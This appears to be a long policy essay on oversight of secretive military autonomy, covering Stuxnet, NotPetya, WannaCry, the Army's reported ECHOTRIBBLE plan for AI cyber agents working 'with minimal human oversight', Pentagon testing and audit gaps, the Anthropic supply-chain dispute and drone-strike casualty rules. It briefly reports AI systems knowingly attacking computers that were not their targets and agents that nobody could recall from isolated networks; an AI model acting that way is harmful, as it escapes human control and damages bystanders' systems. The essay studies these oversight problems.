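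By September 2010, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers. Symantec found infections in more than 155 countries, and about 40% of the infected machines were outside Iran. It could count them because it had begun to monitor the worm's traffic to its makers' servers, which Stuxnet tried to contact whenever it had an internet connection. The attackers could use the same link to send updates. Symantec also traced some 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones. Most owners of infected computers suffered little beyond having to remove the worm, so the limits did much more to prevent damage than to stop it spreading.

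The makers also became less cautious. An early version, in circulation by 2007, could copy itself only through the project files of one industrial program. The versions of 2009 and 2010 spread in many more ways, and the one released in March 2010 accounted for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. Langner's *To kill a centrifuge* describes a similar change in the sabotage, from a complex attack that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges to a simpler one that changed their speed. According to Sanger, President Obama learned in 2010 that the worm had escaped and decided to continue the programme. If so, the president's personal responsibility for the operation ensured that he heard about the failure, but it did not lead him to stop.

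Stuxnet does not support the simple claim that bodies shielded from accountability adopt risky autonomy first, because self-spreading software was already decades old. Robert Morris, a graduate student with no legal protection, released a famous example in 1988 and became the first person convicted under the main American computer crime law. Stuxnet was new in using such software for physical sabotage, which few people outside a government would have had the means or motive to attempt.

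It supports the argument about externalised costs somewhat better. Albright and colleagues worried that countries hostile to the United States would feel entitled to retaliate, perhaps by using a modified copy of the worm against a power grid. That would harm electricity customers, who had no say in the decision.

### NotPetya and WannaCry

In June 2017 attackers hid a worm called NotPetya in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the owner pays, but paying did not restore the files. Unlike Stuxnet, NotPetya did not check for a particular target, and it wrecked computers wherever it could spread. It soon moved beyond Ukraine and crippled the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and a subsidiary of FedEx. It also reached companies in Russia. The White House blamed the Russian military, and one of its officials put the total damage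 at about $10 billion. Russia denied involvement.

The victims had no practical way to make Russia pay. American prosecutors charged six Russian officers in 2020 but could not arrest them. Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who argued that their policies excluded acts of war. Courts in New Jersey ruled against the insurers, the last of which settled in 2024, so insurance companies paid part of the cost of a military operation.

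NotPetya fits the care claim better, since its makers disguised it and let other people bear the losses. Stuxnet was just as deniable, but its makers took far more trouble to limit the harm, so deniability alone cannot explain the difference. American legal review may be part of the reason, as Clarke suggested. The two operations also had different aims. Stuxnet was meant for a single plant and would have failed if somebody had noticed it too soon, whereas being noticed was part of how NotPetya was meant to disrupt a whole economy.

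The harm from the WannaCry worm, which struck a month before NotPetya, began with an agency's secrecy rather than its use of autonomy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit, a tool that takes advantage of a software flaw, for Microsoft Windows. *The Washington Post* reported that the agency used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which was later used in both WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself, and the US government attributed it to North Korea. In May it infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's National Health Service trusts. The British government later estimated that the attack cost the health service £92 million.

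The NSA's operators may have used the exploit with great care, but the agency kept the flaw secret for a long time and then lost the tool, which led to harm at hospitals that had not installed Microsoft's fix. The agency has never publicly accepted responsibility. An AI agent that could navigate networks on its own would be at least as dangerous if it leaked, because whoever took it would need less skill to use it.

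### ECHOTRIBBLE

On October 19, 2026, *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed that US Army Cyber Command wanted AI agents that could find and "neutralize" targets in an adversary's computer systems. Neutralising a target could mean disabling it temporarily or permanently, or deleting it. Human soldiers have done most of this work until now. Biddle obtained documents written for potential contractors, one of which described the programme, code-named ECHOTRIBBLE, as "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

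Part of the plan was already public. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found slides and event pages on the website of the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, which works with the command to find new technology. One page required that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight", including in networks cut off from the internet. In an example on the slides, the software copied itself from a laptop to three other kinds of device. Companies submitted 65 papers, and five companies presented their ideas in October. On October 8 the organisers picked one, which they did not name.

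All of this describes something the Army wants to buy. As of October 20, there was no contract yet. In the slides, a prototype was due around November 23, six months after the planned start of work, but if the six months run from the contract, none is due until spring 2027. A prototype may also fail or stay in a laboratory for years. Special Operations Command's request for AI propaganda tools, reported in The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025), was also a wish list. ECHOTRIBBLE is good evidence of what the command is willing to attempt, but it doesn't yet show that any armed force has released such an agent.

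The command did not answer Biddle's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). The command talks more readily about defence. A week before Biddle's report, *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) described the command's plans for an all-agent team to help protect networks. In an earlier roadmap, published in *Forging the Future*, the U.S. Army did not expect even semi-autonomous agents to arrive fully until 2033. The plans in the ECHOTRIBBLE documents are far more ambitious than that schedule.

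Stuxnet's makers could test its behaviour on a replica because it followed fixed rules. An agent built on a language model works out its own steps, so testers can try only a sample of what it might do. Nobody could recall it from a network with no outside connection. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, told Biddle that giving such a system a mandate to neutralise threats is "incredibly dangerous". He pointed out that AI systems have already knowingly attacked computers that were not their intended targets. The Army could reduce the danger by limiting an agent to a fixed list of targets, as Stuxnet's makers in effect did, but this would remove much of the reason for using one.

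ECHOTRIBBLE would face little outside scrutiny before its use. If the Army used it secretly, the operation would count as a traditional military activity under the 2018 law, so it would not require a presidential finding or advance notice to the intelligence committees. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber tools, so the software would not need the senior approvals required by that directive either. Military lawyers would still have to review it as a weapon, and the president or defence secretary would have to authorise secret operations with it. The defence committees would hear about its use afterwards.

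The Army has been more open about the danger to itself. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* reports that an official asked industry for help using agents securely on the Army's own networks, because an enemy could break in through a vulnerable agent. Shavell's model gives little reason to expect the same care for a foreign hospital that shares a network with the target.

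## Oversight bodies and what they can see or stop

Courts seldom hear cases about military AI, and secrecy keeps most failures out of the news, so scrutiny falls mostly to oversight bodies outside an agency's chain of command. The main American ones are congressional committees, inspectors general, auditors and a privacy board. The Pentagon also has its own officials who test or approve weapons. Most of these bodies and officials are allowed to read secret files, but few can stop a deployment.

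| Check | What it can see | When | Power to stop a deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Covert actions and intelligence programmes | Normally before a covert action starts | None directly, but Congress can refuse the money |
| Armed services committees | Approvals and waivers for autonomous weapons, secret cyber operations | Mostly afterwards | The same |
| Inspectors general | Most of their agency's files | Usually afterwards | None |
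| Government Accountability Office | Pentagon programmes, but much less intelligence work | Months or years later | None |
| Pentagon testing office | Major weapons and other programmes on its list | Before full production | Can delay full production of a major weapon |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Counterterrorism programmes | Mostly afterwards | None |
| Reviewers under Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons | Before development and before fielding | Yes, unless the deputy secretary waives the review |

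### What Congress learns

The armed services committees learn about autonomous weapons later than the intelligence committees learn about covert action. Under PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §130g*, the defence secretary must tell them about a waiver of the directive's requirements within 30 days of the Pentagon issuing it. A drone could be in combat for weeks before any legislator heard that the Pentagon had skipped its review. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it will last.

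The committees also receive an explanation of any change to the directive and, until the end of 2029, a legally required annual report on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons. But Congress has passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. None of these notices would cover software that mistakes water tankers for missile launchers, because it is decision support rather than a weapon.

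Legislators can ask questions, but a letter doesn't oblige anyone to change anything. In June 2026 Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask what protects civilians in countries that host American forces from autonomous weapons, and how the department balances rapid adoption against the risk that an enemy could trick such weapons into killing the wrong people. Congress may also have little interest in oversight. Deeks's explanation, which Patel repeats, is that both parties regard AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China.

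Even a legal deadline may have little effect. In its defence act for 2026, Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a subcommittee to settle who is accountable for AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon had set up none of them by August 2026, after all three deadlines had passed. Chaudhry works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI safety rules, but both writers support faster military adoption of AI and approve of much of the Pentagon's recent deregulation.

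### Reviews of autonomous weapons

The reviews under Directive 3000.09 are the strongest check on paper, because they take place before a system is developed or fielded and a reviewer can refuse approval. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve a system before formal development. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testers advises the reviewers.

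The reviewers all work for the defence secretary, so they are checking their colleagues' work. Their reviews are also secret. DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) reported that officials had said little in public about which systems had gone through review. Outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers have ever rejected a weapon. Knowing that would provide some of the best available evidence about the care claim.

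The directive they apply requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a Congressional Research Service (2026) brief explains that this does not mean a person must approve each attack. A commander who studies the area, decides that the weapon suits it and launches it has exercised judgment, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

A weapon can also move between categories without a hardware change. Tan describes the Altius, an Anduril drone that can find and track targets and carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the military can treat the drone as semi-autonomous and avoid the senior reviews. A software update could remove that step from drones already in service. That should lead to a new review, but the reviewers would depend on the programme's managers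 to tell them about the update.

The administration set a deadline of early September 2026 for rewriting the directive. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

### The strategy of January 9, 2026

The AI strategy that Sullivan cites as evidence of a race is a six-page memorandum from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Department of War (2026). In its best-known sentence, Hegseth says that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", but he does not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its makers intended, while officials often use it for agreement between offices. The sentence comes in a paragraph about adoption rates, so he may have meant either, but in both cases he is telling staff to risk imperfect alignment rather than delay.

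The measurements Hegseth orders probably matter more than the slogan. Officials must report monthly on how fast the main projects deploy AI, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for the mission. Suppliers must also meet a benchmark for "objectivity", by which Hegseth means freedom from ideological tuning, but he sets no benchmark for error rates or civilian harm. A team whose software misidentified tankers would be penalized only if somebody counted the resulting strikes as mission failures.

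Hegseth lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, along with slow contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board may waive any requirement that does not come from a statute, and few of the Pentagon's rules on AI are statutory. Its ethical principles for AI, its plan for implementing them and Directive 3000.09 are all internal policy. Hegseth does not say whether the board may waive the directive's weapon reviews. If the board waived them under its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that this was not a waiver "under" the directive and that it therefore did not have to notify Congress.

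The strategy also gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into all contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not add their own limits. Leaving the limits to the law is reasonable in a democracy, but there is very little law on military AI, and the executive can rewrite most of the existing rules. A classified annex covers further projects that Hegseth wants to speed up, so the public cannot know whether their safeguards are stricter or weaker than those of the other projects.

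The strategy puts much power in one office. The under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, sets up the board that waives requirements and is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. He also supervises the Pentagon's chief AI office, which is responsible for AI safety policy. That office reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). Supporters said the move would bring research and deployment closer together. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the office's predecessor, thought the armed forces would see the move as a sign that AI was not a priority. He was worried about slower adoption rather than weaker safety.

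### The testing office

Congress created the post of director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director oversees tests in realistic conditions and reports the results to Congress and the defence secretary. By law, a major weapons programme cannot go into full production until those tests are complete and the director has reported. The director cannot forbid production if the results are bad. Many AI programmes are also too small, or change too quickly, to fall under the full-production rule.

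In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 government employees to 46 and ended its contractor support, allowing seven days for the change. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Counting contractors, the office lost about three quarters of its people. Kane and Chaudhry say that he halved the staff, which is true of the government employees alone. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list and has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months.

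The armed services still test new weapons through their own agencies, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services to check those tests. For AI, the Pentagon relies heavily on benchmarks that the suppliers provide. Maven began as the drone-footage programme and now proposes targets. Kane and Chaudhry found that its latest public test results date from 2024. An Army corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software may be much better now, but the Pentagon has no independent way to measure that.

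The officials who weakened the testing office through these cuts also ordered everyone to adopt AI faster. The rivalry with China and Russia appears to have stayed the same, since the cuts were not a response to a lighter threat from either country. But if adoption speeds up, we still won't be able to tell how much of the change came from the loss of testers and how much from the order.

### Inspectors and auditors

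An inspector general works inside an agency but reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. The Pentagon's inspector general has broad access to files, but the defence secretary can block an inquiry that touches operational plans or intelligence, and must then explain the decision to Congress. In an evaluation finished in late 2024, the inspector general's office found that the Pentagon's chief AI office had issued its basic policies so late that other parts of the department did not know what it was responsible for. The evaluation covered management, not whether any system worked safely. President Trump dismissed Robert Storch, the inspector general who signed it, along with other inspectors general in January 2025.

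The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which is outside the Pentagon, audits federal agencies for Congress. On October 14, 2026, it published *Artificial Intelligence*, the most detailed public account of how the Pentagon supervises its AI. The report covers "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its effort to make AI safe and trustworthy. In 2022 the department divided this work into 64 tasks, 29 of which were still unfinished in April 2026.

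The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), officials blamed other priorities, and staff in four parts of the Pentagon had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. The council still has no charter, so GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

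GAO also asked ten military services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. The projects included target recognition software and AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* gives the answers:

- Four of the ten said that no requirement for their project matched the Pentagon's principles for Responsible AI.
- Four had not identified the project's operational risks.
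- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor its output after deployment, while seven said that somebody would.

Some of the reasons had to do with secrecy. The Marine Corps said the Pentagon's tools for checking AI were not available on classified networks, and the Air Force complained that suppliers would not reveal enough about their models. This combination of classified networks and closed models comes close to Deeks's double black box.

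The survey gives the care claim only modest support. GAO cautions that ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and probably had more. Some projects might also lack a monitoring plan only because they are at an early stage. Nobody has asked ten hospitals or banks the same questions, and their answers might be no better. Hegseth's strategy came after the survey ended in August 2025, so it cannot have caused the gaps GAO found.

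Audits are also slow. GAO began this one in September 2024 and published it 25 months later, by which time suppliers had replaced their models several times. It recommended a charter for the council and a plan for staffing, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email, though this does not guarantee that it will act. In December 2023 GAO had told the Pentagon to define and count its AI workforce, and by September 2025 GAO had received no update.

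### A privacy board and two European models

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an independent agency that can read classified files on counterterrorism programmes. It advises and publishes reports, but it cannot order anyone to stop a programme and has no authority over weapons. Its reports have covered some uses of AI, for example face recognition at airports. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needs to open new investigations.

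Britain and the Netherlands have given outsiders more power over secret agencies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, leads a group of judges who must approve most warrants for interception and hacking after a minister has signed them and, except in emergencies, before the operation starts. The commissioner's inspectors visit the agencies afterwards and publish a yearly count of errors, including those made by the intelligence services.

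The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services, the CTIVD, supervises both the civilian and the military service. Under a temporary law that took effect in July 2024, it can order the services to stop some ongoing hacking and bulk data operations and to delete what they collected. The services can appeal to the country's highest administrative court. Dutch law also forbids the services from taking measures against a person based solely on automated data analysis.

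The British check suits one-off decisions, such as whether to hack a particular phone. The Dutch committee's power suits AI better, because a lawful system may behave differently after an update. Neither body examines weapons or targeting, which both countries leave to their defence ministries. But both show that agencies can still function when outsiders can veto their secret work. The British error count also shows that an agency can publish figures about its mistakes without revealing its methods.

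### Can a supplier act as a check?

A company that trains a model usually learns about its faults before any customer does, and it can refuse to sell. Deeks counts technology companies among several "nontraditional" checks on the executive. Patel doubted in July 2025 that these companies would restrain anyone, because AI companies were urging the government to adopt their products. A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested both views a few months later.

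Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude in lethal autonomous warfare and in mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth's strategy did not allow such restrictions. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused on February 26. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), Amodei explained that autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to power them.

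On March 3 Hegseth formally designated Claude a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the department's reasons. Besides the refusal itself, Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change its models and an episode in which one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. He feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic said that this was a misunderstanding and that it had no remote "kill switch".

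The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, set aside one of the designations. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and had no real basis for thinking it would sabotage its model, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Her ruling remains in effect.

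On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that, under the broader law governing this label, a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever the supplier's motives. The judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble. But the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and they did not think the Pentagon could be expected to keep using old ones. They also rejected the claim that officials were punishing Anthropic for its views, noting that the company had refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential.

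Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at sabotage and deception, and said that a company openly enforcing its contract is doing neither. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

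Patel was right that resistance by AI companies would achieve little, though wrong that no company would resist. Central Command used Claude to propose targets in the war with Iran, which Anthropic's two prohibitions did not cover. On May 1 the Pentagon increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight. In June, Trump issued a memorandum on AI and national security directing agencies to end contracts with companies that restrict how they use a model. Anthropic could keep its own model out of autonomous weapons, but it could not prevent other companies' models from being used in them.

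The refusal may not have prevented any deployment, even in the short term, because the Pentagon is not publicly known to have put any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. So far it has mainly made the subject public. A supplier's veto would also be an odd way to control an army, because voters cannot remove a chief executive and commanders have good reason to worry about software whose maker might object in the middle of a war. Kane and Chaudhry share that concern, but they argue that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim that it alone should judge how to use these models.

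### Proposals for reform

Deeks would rely mainly on Congress. She proposes a framework statute that restricts high-risk AI in national security and prohibits AI in nuclear command and control. Agencies would have to report high-risk systems much as they now report covert actions and risky cyber operations. The president would also have to notify Congress of certain decisions involving AI, as presidents already do when they send troops into hostilities. A joint committee on AI would help legislators build expertise. Inside the executive branch, she would add an expert board with access to secrets, perhaps modelled on the privacy board.

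Patel supports most of this but doubts that notification would work as planned. A covert action or a troop deployment is a single event that an official can describe in a letter. Targeting software may run day and night and produce thousands of recommendations, so Congress would have to decide which of them require notice. Legislators would also need to know what to ask for, such as an inventory, test results or simulations, and they and their staff may not be able to judge what they receive.

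Congress could avoid the problem of volume by tying notices to changes in a system instead of to its decisions. An agency might have to report when it first uses a model to propose targets, when it removes a human approval step, or when errors in a sample of checked cases pass a set limit. In the tanker example, the third rule would have caught the fault only if somebody had been checking a sample of strikes, so a duty to notify is of little use without people to do the checking.

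Deeks also wants "radical transparency" about why agencies use AI and how they test it, but Patel expects secretive agencies to answer with boilerplate. She has more faith in specific disclosures that Congress orders by law. She notes that Congress required officials to consider declassifying important opinions of the secret surveillance court, and that the public has learned from those opinions how some programmes work and whether agencies obeyed the rules. Patel would also set minimum staffing levels for oversight offices, let them report directly to the committees, and consider splitting the role of chief AI officers, who now both promote AI and police it. Staffing should probably come first, since GAO found three of ten posts filled.

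A bill that Senator Coons's office (2026) published in June would require personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons and to monitor them consistently. The quoted phrase is as vague as it is in the directive, so the Pentagon's own officials could still decide what "appropriate" means. But if the requirement became law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive it and a new defence secretary could not delete it.

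### Does oversight slow adoption?

Hegseth treats testing and approval as obstacles, and the claim that weaker checks lead to earlier deployment rests on a similar assumption. The Pentagon's earlier leaders instead intended their 2022 plan for Responsible AI to speed adoption, on the theory that people hesitate to use what they do not trust. Kane and Chaudhry likewise argue that commanders will only field what has passed a test they believe in, and that soldiers will work around a tool whose faults nobody has identified.

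Recent events support the theory only in part. Central Command's staff evidently trusted AI enough to have it propose about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, although nobody had published an independent test of the system for two years. Too much trust can be as dangerous as too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in a largely automatic mode shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen, partly because crews had learned to accept the system's output. Honest tests would help people match their trust to the software's quality, which would speed up some deployments and delay others.

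Removing the checks has not obviously made the Pentagon faster either. Hegseth gave his priority AI projects until July 2026 to hold their first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry report that the projects missed the deadline and that the department has not said where they stand. They blame shortages of engineers, computing power, usable data and testers, as well as security approvals that often take more than a year. The Barrier Removal Board's power to waive rules does not give the department more engineers with security clearances.

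## The armed drone programme as a test case

Armed drones have been used for more than twenty years, and in that time the same agencies have carried out similar strikes under different rules. Military AI is too new to have a comparable history of rules tightening and loosening. The CIA ran part of the drone programme covertly while the armed forces ran the rest more openly, so comparing the two might also show whether the more protected agency took more risks.

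### Who would take the shot

In 2000 the United States sometimes knew where Osama bin Laden was, but never reliably enough to attack. Military planners proposed looking for him with the Predator, an Air Force drone that sent back video. The 9/11 Commission found that the CIA and the Pentagon argued over who should pay until the White House made them share the cost. The drone first flew over Afghanistan in September 2000 and twice filmed a tall man in white at a compound near Kandahar. Analysts decided that he was probably bin Laden, but the Predator carried no weapons.

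The Air Force then worked on fitting the drone with Hellfire missiles. Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, wanted to send Predators back as soon as the weather allowed. The CIA's counterterrorism chief wanted to wait for the armed version, because he feared the Taliban would shoot down an unarmed one and show the wreck on television.

George Tenet, the CIA's director, questioned whether he should operate an armed drone. He asked who would be in the chain of command, who would take the shot, and whether the country's leaders were comfortable with the CIA acting outside normal military command. Two senior colleagues said either of them would be happy to pull the trigger. Tenet was appalled and told them that neither they nor he had the authority to do it. The agency had other worries. A Predator cost about $3 million, and the CIA and the Pentagon disagreed about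 who should pay if one went down. Engineers had designed the missile to destroy tanks, and it could not yet hit a moving vehicle.

On August 1, 2001, senior officials concluded that the CIA could legally kill bin Laden with the armed drone as an act of self-defence. They did not decide who would pay, who would authorise a strike or who would fire. On September 4 their superiors discussed which agency should fire and agreed that the drone was needed but not ready.

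This fits poorly with a simple version of the claim that shielded bodies move first. The CIA was about as well protected from accountability as an agency can be. The strike would have been covert, no Afghan could have sued, and officials had agreed that it was legal. Its director still held back, and his questions suggest that he expected someone in the United States to have to answer for the strike. His doubts may not have delayed anything, since the Commission concluded that the debates had little effect on when the weapon was ready. The Air Force set the pace of development, and General John Jumper, who directed the work, told the Commission he would be shocked to find any project since the 1980s that had moved faster.

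The evidence for the care claim is slightly stronger. The Commission lists money, authority and the missile's performance as the problems that worried the CIA's managers. It does not list danger to bystanders, though officials may have raised it in discussions that the Commission did not describe.

The CIA's hesitation ended quickly after September 11, and armed Predators were flying over Afghanistan within weeks. The agency's protection from lawsuits had not increased since August, but the president had given it wider authority to kill, Congress had authorised force, and the public wanted al-Qaeda destroyed. The agency was already well protected when demand was moderate, but it acted only once demand rose. Wartime demand and secrecy then grew together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

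### Strikes on patterns of behaviour

In November 2002 the CIA used a Predator drone to kill an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen, far from any declared battlefield. In 2004 the agency began drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas. Besides targeting particular people, it carried out "signature strikes" on unidentified men who behaved like militants. *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021) gives the example of young men doing jumping jacks at what looked like a training camp. The method depends on how well such behaviour distinguishes fighters from everyone else, and in a region where many men carry rifles, a wedding party can look like a convoy of militants.

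President Obama authorised strikes outside declared war zones at ten times the rate of his predecessor, or one every 5.4 days on average. Raman and colleagues attribute this partly to moral hazard, because drones put no American crews at risk. Obama later said that the "machinery of it started becoming too easy". His account fits the earlier worked example, in which legal protection mattered most when the agency itself would lose little from a failure. But the United States risked little in these strikes because the drones had no pilot on board, and an army that had to pay damages would have had that advantage too.

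The CIA ran the strikes in Pakistan, where the United States was not officially fighting. Military special operations forces ran those in Somalia, and both operated in Yemen. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of how officials approved strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Commanders needed the approval of seven decision makers, including the president, and a single objection stopped the strike. Commanders also needed two independent kinds of intelligence showing that the target belonged to an approved terrorist group, and there could be no intelligence that contradicted this.

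Outsiders cannot compare the CIA's strikes in Yemen with the military's because no official figures separate them. The comparison would be ideal, since both faced the same enemy there with different degrees of secrecy. In 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, gave an opinion that goes against the claim. She said that the CIA had shown patience and discretion and that the military had not done as well. Feinstein had seen secret evidence, but her committee supervised the CIA, so she had some stake in its record.

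For years the American government would not officially confirm its drone strikes in Pakistan, although officials often alluded to them. In June 2011 John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, said that there had not been a single "collateral" death in nearly a year. Three months earlier, two missiles fired by a drone had killed dozens of people at a jirga, a meeting of elders, in the town of Datta Khel (recounted in a War on the Rocks article on the programme). Local people said that most of the dead were civilians who had come to settle a dispute over a mine, while American officials insisted anonymously that they were militants. Because the programme was secret, nobody could make Brennan produce evidence for his claim.

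### Why the counts disagree

The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2016) published the first official total in July 2016, counting 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. It estimated that they killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 civilians (Long War Journal, *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’*, 2016). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit that collected reports of each strike, put civilian deaths over the same years at 380 to 801. The midpoint of its range is more than six times the official midpoint.

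Part of the gap comes from how people were classified as combatants, and the administration itself gave this reason, according to *The Washington Times* (2016). In 2012 *The New York Times* had reported that officials in effect counted every man of fighting age in a strike zone as a combatant unless later intelligence cleared him. ODNI denied this in 2016. Under any rule, someone had to classify the unidentified dead, using information from the agencies that had approved the strikes.

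The two sides also used different evidence. The government had drone footage and intercepted calls, while the Bureau relied mainly on news reports, official statements and local sources. Local sources can be wrong in either direction. New America's *The United States Should Provide a Detailed Accounting of its Operations* quotes a former Associated Press bureau chief who found that Yemenis blamed American planes even when their own government had bombed them.

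The official total combined drone strikes with special operations raids and attacks by crewed aircraft. It gave no dates or places, so a researcher who thought a particular village had been left out could not check.

Some people close to the government thought its figures were too low. An official whom Raman and colleagues identify as the author of the Obama administration's strike policy told them that "the U.S. figures undercount civilian casualties". CNA, a research organisation that works mainly for the US Navy, also concluded that open sources pointed to more civilian deaths than official statements suggested. These assessments make the official range hard to accept, though they do not show that the Bureau's figures are right.

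Totals for other periods are not comparable with these. Brookings, for instance, cites the Bureau's estimate that American strikes killed 800 to 1,750 civilians between 2002 and 2020, but that estimate includes Afghanistan.

### Did the "near certainty" rule save lives?

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013), then secret, required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. The earlier standard was "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths. The department that proposed a target was also the first to judge whether it was lawful, and a critic quoted by Raman and colleagues called the system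 "little more than self-regulation".

Obama later gave Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International some of the credit for the tighter rules. He thought their criticism was sometimes unfair but said the "noise, attention, fuss" probably kept powerful agencies on their toes. If so, public exposure influenced even a covert programme that no court would review.

Raman and colleagues tried to measure the effect in Pakistan using the Bureau's data. They fitted one trend to the months before the rule took effect and another to the months after, then measured the jump between the two at that date. This method, called regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else affecting civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same time.

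The study sets the date at July 2011, almost two years before the announcement, because officials who had applied the policy said in interviews that it was already taking effect by then. The table below rearranges the study's totals, which use the midpoint of the Bureau's range for each strike.

| Period | Strikes | People killed | Civilians killed | Civilians per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 2,256 | 607 | 2.3 |
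| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 680 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 334 | 7 | 0.1 |

The researchers estimated that the rule prevented about 12 civilian deaths a month, or two per strike. In a separate simulation, they assigned each later strike the civilian death toll of one of Obama's earlier strikes, chosen at random, and concluded that the rule had prevented 320 deaths in all.

The fall in deaths is large enough to be convincing, but the estimate of how much the rule contributed is much less certain. The estimate of 12 deaths a month is statistically significant by the usual test (p = 0.03), but not by a more cautious test that allows for uncertainty in the study's correction for bias (p = 0.07). When the researchers compared four years on each side of the date instead of 22 months, the estimate shrank to between eight and nine deaths, and the evidence from the cautious test was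 weaker still (p = 0.14). They found no significant jump when they analysed individual strikes instead of monthly totals.

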